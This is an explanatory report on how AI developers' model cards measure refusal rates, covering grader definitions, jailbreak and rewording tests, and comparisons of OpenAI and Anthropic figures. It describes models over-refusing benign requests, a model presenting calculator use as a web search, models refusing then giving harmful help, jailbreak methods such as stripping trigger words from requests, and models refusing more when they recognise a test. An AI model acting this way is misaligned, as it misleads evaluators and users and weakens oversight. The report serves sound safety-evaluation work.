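# Refusal rates in model cards, and what they leave out when prompts change

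## What a refusal rate in a model card measures

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, safeguards and limits. Some developers call it a system card, often when it also covers protections outside the model, such as programs that block dangerous questions before they reach it. In cards for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers often report a refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmful requests. This rate measures how hard the model is to misuse only under certain conditions, which are easy to miss.

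Model cards predate today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages and gave examples for two small systems, which detected smiling faces and toxic comments. The paper recommended that developers break results down by group and by condition, because errors in commercial systems such as face recognition had come to light only after people were using them.

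A chatbot will write about almost anything, so its developer has to decide what it should decline to write and then train it to decline. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023 by having contractors rate the model's answers and telling them to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes tests that measure how likely a model is to produce banned content when a prompt asks for it. OpenAI used these tests to compare versions during training and to compare different models, and it published a comparison with GPT-3.5.

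In the White House's voluntary commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), several companies promised to publish a report for every major new model, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing. The commitments don't require a particular metric or a common set of test prompts. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues later described the benchmarks that developers reported as relatively narrow and idiosyncratic.

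### The terms

To illustrate the terms with a harmless example, suppose a bookshop has trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. The question "Who is the murderer?" then represents the harmful request.

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, such as "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending." Refusals can be hard to classify because a chatbot can apologise, decline, and then name the murderer two sentences later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore sort replies by what the model delivered, regardless of what it claimed to be doing.

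Partial compliance lies between refusing and answering. For example, the chatbot will not name the murderer but mentions that the butler and the doctor are innocent, which leaves two suspects. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, uses the term for a reply that refuses but still includes meaningful information about what was requested, and treats it as a failure in its own right. Li and colleagues look for a recognisable part of the requested output. Heverin would probably count the hint about the butler as partial compliance, but Li and colleagues might not.

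A safe completion is a response that breaks no safety policy, whether it refuses or gives harmless help. The bookshop's chatbot could describe the novel's setting and opening chapters and stop there. The term comes from OpenAI, where Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argued against training a model to sort requests into those it answers fully and those it turns down flat. A model trained that way reacts to how innocent a request sounds, they wrote, and the approach fits badly where a general answer is safe and a detailed one is dangerous. Their method scores the answer instead: the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a polite refusal with useful alternatives can still earn a good deal. (They also use "safe-completion" more narrowly, for high-level guidance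 as opposed to a direct answer or a refusal.)

This change in training also changed what OpenAI counts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a metric for banned content called "not_unsafe", the share of responses that did not violate the company's policy. Refusals and harmless help both count as passes, so the score is not a refusal rate, although the two often appear in the same place in a card and both run from zero to one.

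Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, as when a bookshop's chatbot will not tell a customer who wrote a novel. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so a refusal rate means little without an over-refusal rate beside it.

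A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In the bookshop example, a customer might pose as the novel's editor and ask the chatbot to check the last chapter. A perturbation is a change to a prompt's wording, style, language or format that is meant to keep the request the same, such as asking who the murderer is in French or without capital letters. If the chatbot refused the original question but answers the French one, Heverin calls the result a refusal escape. A perturbation can come from someone who simply writes differently, but it is also a jailbreak if an attacker chooses it because it works.

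The grader is the person or program, usually another language model, that classifies each response. Graders need written rules, and good rules treat refusal and harm as separate questions. In training GPT-4, OpenAI used a grading model that was asked whether a message was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained harmful content. The permitted answers included "neither". The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) adds scores for how specific and how convincing the reply is, because a reply can sound compliant without containing anything useful.

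### The formula and its limits

The nominal refusal rate is a simple fraction:

refusal rate = refused prompts ÷ all harmful prompts tested

The tester gives the model each prompt once, in its original wording. The refusal rate is the number of harmful prompts the model refuses divided by the number of harmful prompts tested. The over-refusal rate is the same calculation for harmless prompts.

Researchers who study attacks report the attack success rate instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. The paper describes the name as misleading, because researchers usually count the goals an attacker reached rather than individual attempts. Its framework also covers an attacker who sends the request unchanged, so a plain refusal test is an attack test with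 the weakest possible attack. But a 90% refusal rate on harmful prompts does not necessarily mean a 10% attack success rate, because a response can fall short of a refusal without being judged undesirable.

The subtraction works when every reply falls into one of two boxes, "refused and harmless" or "not refused and harmful". Replies do not always oblige. Write *h* for the share of non-refusals that contain harmful help, and *g* for the share of refusals that contain it anyway, after the apology. For prompts asked once,

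attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × *h* + refusal rate × *g*

This reduces to one minus the refusal rate if *h* is 1 and *g* is 0, or if the harmless non-refusals and the harmful refusals happen to be equal in number. Defining refusal by content, as Li and colleagues do, makes *g* zero, but no comparable definition fixes *h*. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a grader that labels each reply separately for refusal and for harm, and warns that the absence of a refusal does not prove that the model complied.

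Tests classify these in-between replies differently, so the same kind of reply could raise the refusal rate in one test and lower it in another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an on-topic answer without actionable specifics as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. The grader in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) could label replies only as refusing, hedging or engaging, and it labelled replies that steered the user towards support resources as engaging, although nothing in them met the harmful request.

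### A model that refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer reports in a model card that its model refused 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 90%. Someone then reads all 1,000 replies and sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| What the reply does | Replies |
|---|---|
| Refuses and gives nothing harmful | 880 |
| Opens with a refusal, then gives the full harmful answer | 20 |
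| Does not refuse, and gives only harmless help | 45 |
| Does not refuse, and gives part of the harmful answer | 25 |
| Does not refuse, and gives the full harmful answer | 30 |

A program that searches for stock refusal phrases finds 900 refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common grader of this type, which scores any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack. It would put the attack success rate for these replies at 10%. A human reader finds harmful content in 75 replies (7.5%), or 50 (5%) if only complete answers count. With *h* at 55 out of 100 and *g* at 20 out of 900, the formula's two terms are 5.5% and 2%, which add up to the same 7.5%.

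The refusal rate also changes with the definition of a refusal, even though the model's behavior stays the same. The rate is 88% if a reply must both decline the request and withhold the harmful content. It is 92.5% if any reply that doesn't deliver the harmful content counts, which is also the share of safe completions.

If refusals contain nothing harmful, a 90% refusal rate means that a single plain request succeeds between 0 and 10% of the time. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives the top of that range, so a published figure can make a model look worse than it is. If some refusals do contain harmful material, the success rate could be higher than 10%.

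The other condition is that the tester asks each prompt only once. In the simple case where all 100 non-refusals are harmful, a second round with the same 1,000 prompts may give different results, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the model again refuses 900 requests and gives harmful answers to 100, but only 50 of those 100 were also answered in the first round, the refusal rate is still 90% in each round and overall. But the model has now given harmful help on 150 different requests. Nguyen and colleagues give the usual rule for several attempts, that a request counts as a success if any attempt succeeds, and by that rule the attack success rate is 15%. It would have been 10% if the rounds had overlapped completely and 20% if they had not overlapped at all. Averaging over more replies makes the refusal rate steadier, but the attack success rate can still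 exceed the share of replies that are harmful, because an attacker needs only one harmful reply to a request.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the 1,000 prompts were a random draw from all the harmful requests that concern the developer, the 95% margin of error on the 90% refusal rate would be about two percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction for attack success rates. They worry mainly about systematic mismeasurement, which a larger sample does not fix.

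Someone who knows only that the model refused 900 of 1,000 prompts still lacks the answers to these questions:

1. Which prompts did the developer use? A thousand blunt requests for obviously forbidden things make an easier test than a thousand requests that could come from a student or a criminal.
2. Who judged the replies, and by what rule? The table above yields three refusal rates from one set of replies.
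3. Which version of the model did the developer test? OpenAI analysed both an early and a launch version of GPT-4 in one card. The model may also have run alone or behind the system-level safeguards, such as blocking classifiers, that surround the finished product.
4. What happens when someone rewords the request? The 900 refusals are refusals of 900 particular strings of text.
5. What happens on a second try, or a hundredth? The number of tries an attacker may make in a test is the attempt budget, and here it was one.
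6. What happens against an attacker who adapts? A fixed list of prompts is a static test, in which no prompt depends on the model's last answer. A person who wants something from a chatbot can read the refusal and try another approach.

After a look at the figures that developers currently publish, the sections that follow take up these questions in this order.

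## What developers publish about refusals and robustness

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed figures on how their models respond to harmful requests. OpenAI's main figure is the share of responses that break none of its policies, and Anthropic's is the share that do not help with the harm the user asked for. Neither is strictly a refusal rate, because a model can meet either standard without refusing. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below describe the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the finished product.

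### OpenAI's production benchmarks

The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begin with the Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases its models were not yet handling well, because earlier models had come close to full marks on its older tests. It cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations.

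OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card (2026), published the month before, shows roughly how high such scores usually are. It covers the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The table shows the share of responses that broke no policy.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
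| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 95.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 93.9% | 92.2% |

OpenAI found a statistically significant difference between Sol and the June update in only two categories, gore and sexual content. It doesn't publish margins of error, but readers can guess from the scores how small some of the test sets are. All six models in the full table scored 100%, 98.2% or 96.5% on hate. If each conversation counts once, the smallest set that fits those scores has 57 conversations, of which Sol would have failed one and the June update two. The smallest set that fits the extremism scores has 53, of which Sol would have failed five (90.6%) and the June update three (94.3%).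 The real sets may be larger, but small sets would explain why the gap of almost four percentage points in extremism was not significant.

Identifying what OpenAI tested requires the model's version and reasoning setting as well as its name. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 60.4% on gore at first, 79.7% after an update in May and 82.7% after another in June. In August, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use because OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its product ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, since most people use the model that way.

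Even for one version and one topic, a card can contain several scores. The August card has four for GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm:

- 98.7% on a test of standards for users under 18
- 93.4% on the production benchmark
- 92.3% on prompts that combine text and images
- 90.1% in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses

The failure rate in the last test is more than seven times that in the first. The score on the last test was also a statistically significant drop from the June update's 96.7%. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity.

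### The change from "not_unsafe" to safe completion

In August OpenAI still called its metric "not_unsafe", as it had for GPT-5 a year earlier. In the Astra card the metric is called "safe completion rate", and the "Disallowed Content" section is now headed "Safe Completions". The wording of the definition changed only slightly. A response used to pass if the model produced no output that OpenAI's policies disallow, and now passes if the model's "response and actions" are not disallowed.

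The two rules should give the same result for an ordinary chat, but their results can differ when the model works as an agent, using tools to take actions. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot can manage orders, and a customer asks it to cancel a stranger's order. The chatbot replies that it can't do that, but cancels the order anyway. It would pass a grader that reads only the reply but fail one that also checks the action. OpenAI also applies the new metric to agent tests, which it says judge the model's actions as well as its final response.

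Neither version of the metric separates refusals from harmless help. OpenAI also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra did better on both than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models.

### OpenAI's figures for biology, cybersecurity and jailbreaks

OpenAI reports separate tests for biology and cybersecurity, where it considers the possible harm most severe, and for jailbreaks. The jailbreak figures here come from its static test, a fixed list of adversarial prompts. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which OpenAI gives for this test but not for the others in the table.

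| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests: safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology, dual-use requests: safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Biology, benign requests: not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Cybersecurity, chats from real use: safe responses | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Jailbreaks, biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Jailbreaks, biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
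| Jailbreaks, violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Jailbreaks, violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests but withstood 10.3% of severe biology jailbreaks. A reader could not infer the second figure from the first. The two tests use different prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of rewording alone. The jailbreak test was also bound to be hard for Sol, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts and instructed them to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI describes those earlier models' low scores as expected and unrepresentative of real traffic.

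The same history makes Astra's scores harder to interpret. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the high scores are evidence that Astra learned more than how to recognise the attacks it trained on. But all the attackers wrote their prompts to target older models, and an attacker that targeted Astra might do better.

In cybersecurity, Astra did far better than Sol against jailbreaks but slightly worse on chats from real use (97.0% against 98.3%). Without a margin of error, readers cannot tell whether the second difference is real.

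OpenAI also reports the card's cybersecurity jailbreak score on a web page about Astra's development, where it writes that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That sentence includes neither an interval nor the source of the prompts. A reader could easily conclude that Sol helped with two in five harmful requests of any kind. The card's inconsistent terms add to the confusion, because its main text treats these figures as refusal rates while its appendix labels the same test's scores "defender success rates".

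The appendix covers two smaller models that OpenAI released later in September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Luna withstood between 73.0% and 89.3% of the static jailbreaks, depending on the category. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when the request is legitimate. The biology results fit that explanation, since Luna refused 4.2% of benign requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

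The Astra card also reports biology results from the outside organisation SecureBio. With safeguards switched on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. SecureBio's test differed from the one in which the unprotected model was safe 99.8% of the time. SecureBio chose its own requests, decided for itself which ones a model should refuse, and counted only blocked requests and replies that did not substantively answer as refusals. A harmless partial answer that OpenAI would pass could therefore count against the model.

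### GPT-6.2

Robustness does not always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the card's highlights. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance, so it adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests. He approved of OpenAI admitting this plainly and added that the adjustment had only partly mitigated the problem.

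SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such weakness in an early variant, which rarely refused requests on the screening-evasion benchmark when the biology classifiers were turned off. Earlier models tested under similar conditions, such as GPT-6 Astra, had behaved differently. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along. SecureBio tested the variants between October 26 and November 13, so the model's own refusal rate on this benchmark rose from close to zero to 100% in under three weeks. A model card could have accurately reported either figure, depending on which variant it described.

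### Anthropic's harmless response rate

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products built on a single model. They differ only in their safeguards, and since Anthropic ran these tests without the additional production safeguards, the results apply to both. (It released their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026.)

Anthropic's main test uses single prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly break its usage policy. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts to which the model responded without facilitating the harm. A second set uses benign prompts on sensitive subjects in the same areas and languages, and Anthropic reports the over-refusal rate for these.

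Anthropic gives two versions of each figure, one for the API and one for the consumer site claude.ai. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, the model receives only the prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic begins every conversation with a system prompt, a text that includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
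|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not offered | 0.03% (± 0.02) | not offered |

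On the API, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses more often than the other recent Claude models: on about 53 prompts in 1,000, compared with 29 for Mythos 5 and 37 for Opus 5. These rates are all low, but Mythos 5.1 failed almost twice as often as Mythos 5.

Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If all 16 policy areas carry equal weight, the model must have scored over 13 points lower on illegal substances for that area to account for more than half of the 1.67-point overall gap.

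In a typical failure, the model refused and then gave harmful material anyway. Counting such replies as refusals makes the model look safer than it is. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose and then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively and that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. The 5.33% failure rate therefore probably includes replies that another grader would have passed.

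Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the five models on the API, but on claude.ai, with the system prompt, it comes within 0.01 points of the highest. Its over-refusal rate rises from zero to 0.34%, which is still the lowest there. The over-refusal rate also depends on the prompts used. In a separate test of political bias, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political prompts on the API, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5.

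Anthropic prints no margin of error beside scores of 0% or 100%, though these scores are also uncertain. Several Claude models scored 100% on a set of 300 harmful prompts about elections. If those prompts were a random sample of such requests, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

Anthropic published its next card, for Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model's harmless response rate as slightly lower than that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. As an agent, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and it refused malicious requests least often.

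### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. The company's policy experts write the simulated user's persona, goals and tactics. Anthropic reports the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

These scores are much lower than the single-prompt scores on the same subjects. On the API, Anthropic reports the following for Mythos 5.1:

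| Subject | Single harmful prompts: harmless | Conversations: appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 84% (± 6) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 60% (± 14) |
| Election integrity | 99.67% (± 0.66) | 90% (± 5) |

The 40% figure for conversations about self-harm can include responses that were inappropriate but did not give dangerous instructions or otherwise facilitate self-harm. For example, the experts who read the transcripts criticised the model for acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief, in responses that consistently discouraged it and directed the user towards human support. Each subject also has its own grading rules, and Anthropic advises against comparing scores between subjects.

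The margins of error are also wide. A margin of 14 points is about what 50 conversations would give, so the differences between the 60% and Mythos 5's 54% or Opus 5's 69% could be due to chance. The system prompt makes a clearer difference. With the claude.ai system prompt, the self-harm score was 94% and the child safety score was 100%. The test detected no difference for elections, where the score was 88% on claude.ai and 90% on the API.

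The experts also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. In an election test, a user asked several times for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but while declining, it described how to make one.

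### Why the figures cannot be set side by side

The companies' tests differ in almost every respect that affects a score.

| Developer | Prompt set | Metric | Attacks included | Attempts and unit scored | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Production Benchmarks | "not_unsafe", now safe completion rate | Not a jailbreak test | One final response | No margins in August |
| OpenAI | Simulated mental health conversations | "not_unsafe" | Adversarial simulated users | Every message | No margins in August |
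| OpenAI | Biology requests | Safe; not over-refused | None described | Not stated | No margins |
| OpenAI | Static jailbreaks | Refusal rate, or defender success rate | Fixed adversarial prompts | Each prompt | 95% intervals |
| OpenAI | Multi-turn jailbreaks | Worst-case defender success rate | Adaptive attackers | Model must withstand every attempt in the budget | OpenAI expects more variance at high budgets |
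| Anthropic | Harmful prompts, 16 areas, seven languages | Harmless response rate | None described | One response | Margins |
| Anthropic | Benign prompts, same areas and languages | Over-refusal rate | None | One response | Margins |
| Anthropic | Simulated conversations | Appropriate response rate | User who steers gradually | Whole conversation | Margins |

Both companies report on self-harm, for example, but they test it with different kinds of prompts. OpenAI built its production benchmark around cases that its own models were handling badly, while Anthropic's single-prompt test uses a broad set of prompts that may pose a risk. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on OpenAI's benchmark, and Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on Anthropic's test through the API. Sol's failure rate is about nine times as high, but the published figures don't show whether it would do worse than Fable on the same prompts.

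In the long conversations the order reverses, with 90.1% for Sol and 60% for Fable 5.1. Here the two companies count different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of the model's *messages* that break no policy, and Anthropic's is the share of *conversations* without a single inappropriate response. Suppose that each of Sol's messages is safe with a probability of 90.1%, independently of the others. The share of conversations with five safe messages out of five would then be

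0.901⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%, almost exactly Fable's score. In practice failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would leave more of the others clean and make the share higher than 59%. Longer conversations would make it lower. Even so, a gap of 30 points between two published figures could come entirely from the choice of denominator.

Each company also grades against its own policies, so one may accept a response that the other counts as a failure. OpenAI ran its August tests with as little reasoning as its products allow, while Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with reasoning on because the model is not available without it.

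### Why OpenAI warns against comparing its own cards

The same problem arises between two cards from one company. OpenAI writes in both the August and September cards that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. Any of these changes can alter a score even if the model stays the same. If OpenAI tightens its policy on gore, responses that used to pass will fail. If it replaces a grader that missed harmful details with one that detects them, the score falls, although the new figure is more accurate. If it replaces easy prompts with hard ones, as it did when it introduced the Production Benchmarks, a better model can score lower than its predecessor.

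Developers also drop or replace tests. By September OpenAI had dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The October card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a multi-turn jailbreak test but no static one. Anthropic replaced its conversation test on influence operations with a broader one. The new test has 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios, and partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful. A model's score on the old test is a poor guide to how it would do on the new one.

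OpenAI published at least five cards between August 6 and November 17, 2026, including the October update and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. A chart of one score from each card would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests.

Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, because both companies include updated scores for older models in their tables. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model, and Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in previous cards because it routinely updates its tests. But these comparisons can still favor the new model when OpenAI builds a test from its existing models' failures, because a new model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it were no safer overall.

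## How the choice of test prompts and grader sets the figure

A developer can change a model's refusal rate by many points without changing the model, by using different test prompts or a different grader.

### Blunt requests, hard cases and ordinary traffic

The easiest test for a model to pass is a list of plainly harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench, two public lists used in much of the research, consist largely of these. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested ten models on both. On AdvBench, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of 3.9% of the requests in their original wording, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none. The average on HarmBench was 10.6%. Grok 4 did worst, with 18% on AdvBench and 36% on HarmBench, so a model's rate can double even between two lists of mostly obvious requests.

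A test is saturated when most models score close to 100% on it. It can still detect that a model has become much worse, but it has almost no room to show an improvement. OpenAI's older Standard evaluations became saturated and were replaced by the harder Production Benchmarks, which do separate models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the harassment score rises from 70.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 82.2% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's 17.8% failure rate is for cases that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, and a different selection would give a different number.

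In the same card's estimate for ordinary use, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The card's two failure rates for the same model and policy therefore differ by a factor of more than 300.

### Forecasting violations in ordinary use

OpenAI gets its figures for ordinary use from a method it calls deployment simulation, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the new replies for violations, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI can grade real conversations in the same way to see how far off the forecast was.

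For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on users' past conversations with GPT-5.5 and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the harassment policy.

The denominator here includes every turn, and most turns contain no harmful request, so this is not a refusal rate. Suppose all the violations came in reply to requests for harassment. If one turn in 1,000 contained such a request, there would be 100 requests in 100,000 turns, and the model would have failed on 8.6% of them. If one turn in 100 contained one, the model would have failed on only 0.86%. The forecast doesn't include a count of harmful requests, so readers can't tell which percentage is closer to the actual failure rate.

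Readers also can't compare the figure of 8.6 with OpenAI's April estimate for GPT-5.5, which was 56 per 100,000 turns for harassment, because OpenAI changed the simulation considerably in between. When it ran both models through the new version, it found no significant difference in harassment, despite the sixfold drop between the two estimates.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or as 6.7. If the same error applied to the harassment forecast of 8.6, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 13, and half of all forecasts miss by more than that. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model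 uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

The July card contains a smaller error, a factor of 1.2, which is easy to mistake for the accuracy of the forecast. OpenAI calculated it by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the result with what the model had done. This checks whether the simulated environment resembles the real one, but it leaves out the other source of error, which is that people may ask a new model for different things.

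Even so, the simulation predicted the direction of change much better than the hard prompts did. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of banned content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven, which is about what chance would give. A better score on a hard set is therefore weak evidence that violations will become rarer in use. The simulation came closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to its predecessor's.

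For someone worried about deliberate misuse, the study's main weakness is that it left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, and an attacker might well prefer one of those. It also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing, which makes sense, since an average over ordinary users is weak evidence of what a determined one could get.

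### Prompts that flatter the model

Public test prompts can make a model look safer than it is. A developer can train on them, either deliberately or because they were in text it collected from the web, and the model may then refuse those prompts without having learned to refuse similar ones. If a model saw half of a test's prompts in training and refused all of them, but refused only 80% of new requests of the same kind, it would score 90%. Exposure could also lower the score, since papers about failures often print the bad answer next to the prompt. Either way, the score would no longer show how often the model refuses unfamiliar requests. Measuring that requires new prompts that are kept private.

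Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the list. When they kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, using a somewhat looser threshold, 207 were left. If a model has learned to refuse one of these repeated requests, its refusal rate counts that several times.

The other feature is the wording. The two lists are full of what Golchin and Wetter call triggering cues, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". Someone who wants help with a theft has good reason to leave these out. When Golchin and Wetter removed the cues but kept the harmful purpose, models that had refused nearly all the original requests answered most of the new ones. Their rewrites also moved some requests into invented settings, so the missing words may not explain the whole effect.

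Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' private tests and safety training rely on the same cues. Their indirect evidence is that the method worked on every model they tried, regardless of developer. Their claim that real attackers rarely write so bluntly is plausible, but they compared the lists with school maths problems, not with messages from real attackers. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks should suffer less from this problem because they come from real conversations, although outsiders cannot inspect the prompts to check.

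### Models that recognise a test

A model might also refuse more often because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests. The conventional tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave, and did not include lists of harmful requests. Their format often revealed that they were tests.

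Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites work in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a cue to the prompt that it was part of a safety evaluation. Across four models and six languages, the cue raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9.

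*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined points in models' written reasoning where the model had remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers let the model continue from each point, once with the remark and once without it. In the closest comparison, remarks about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 points, while remarks about a test of ability made no significant difference.

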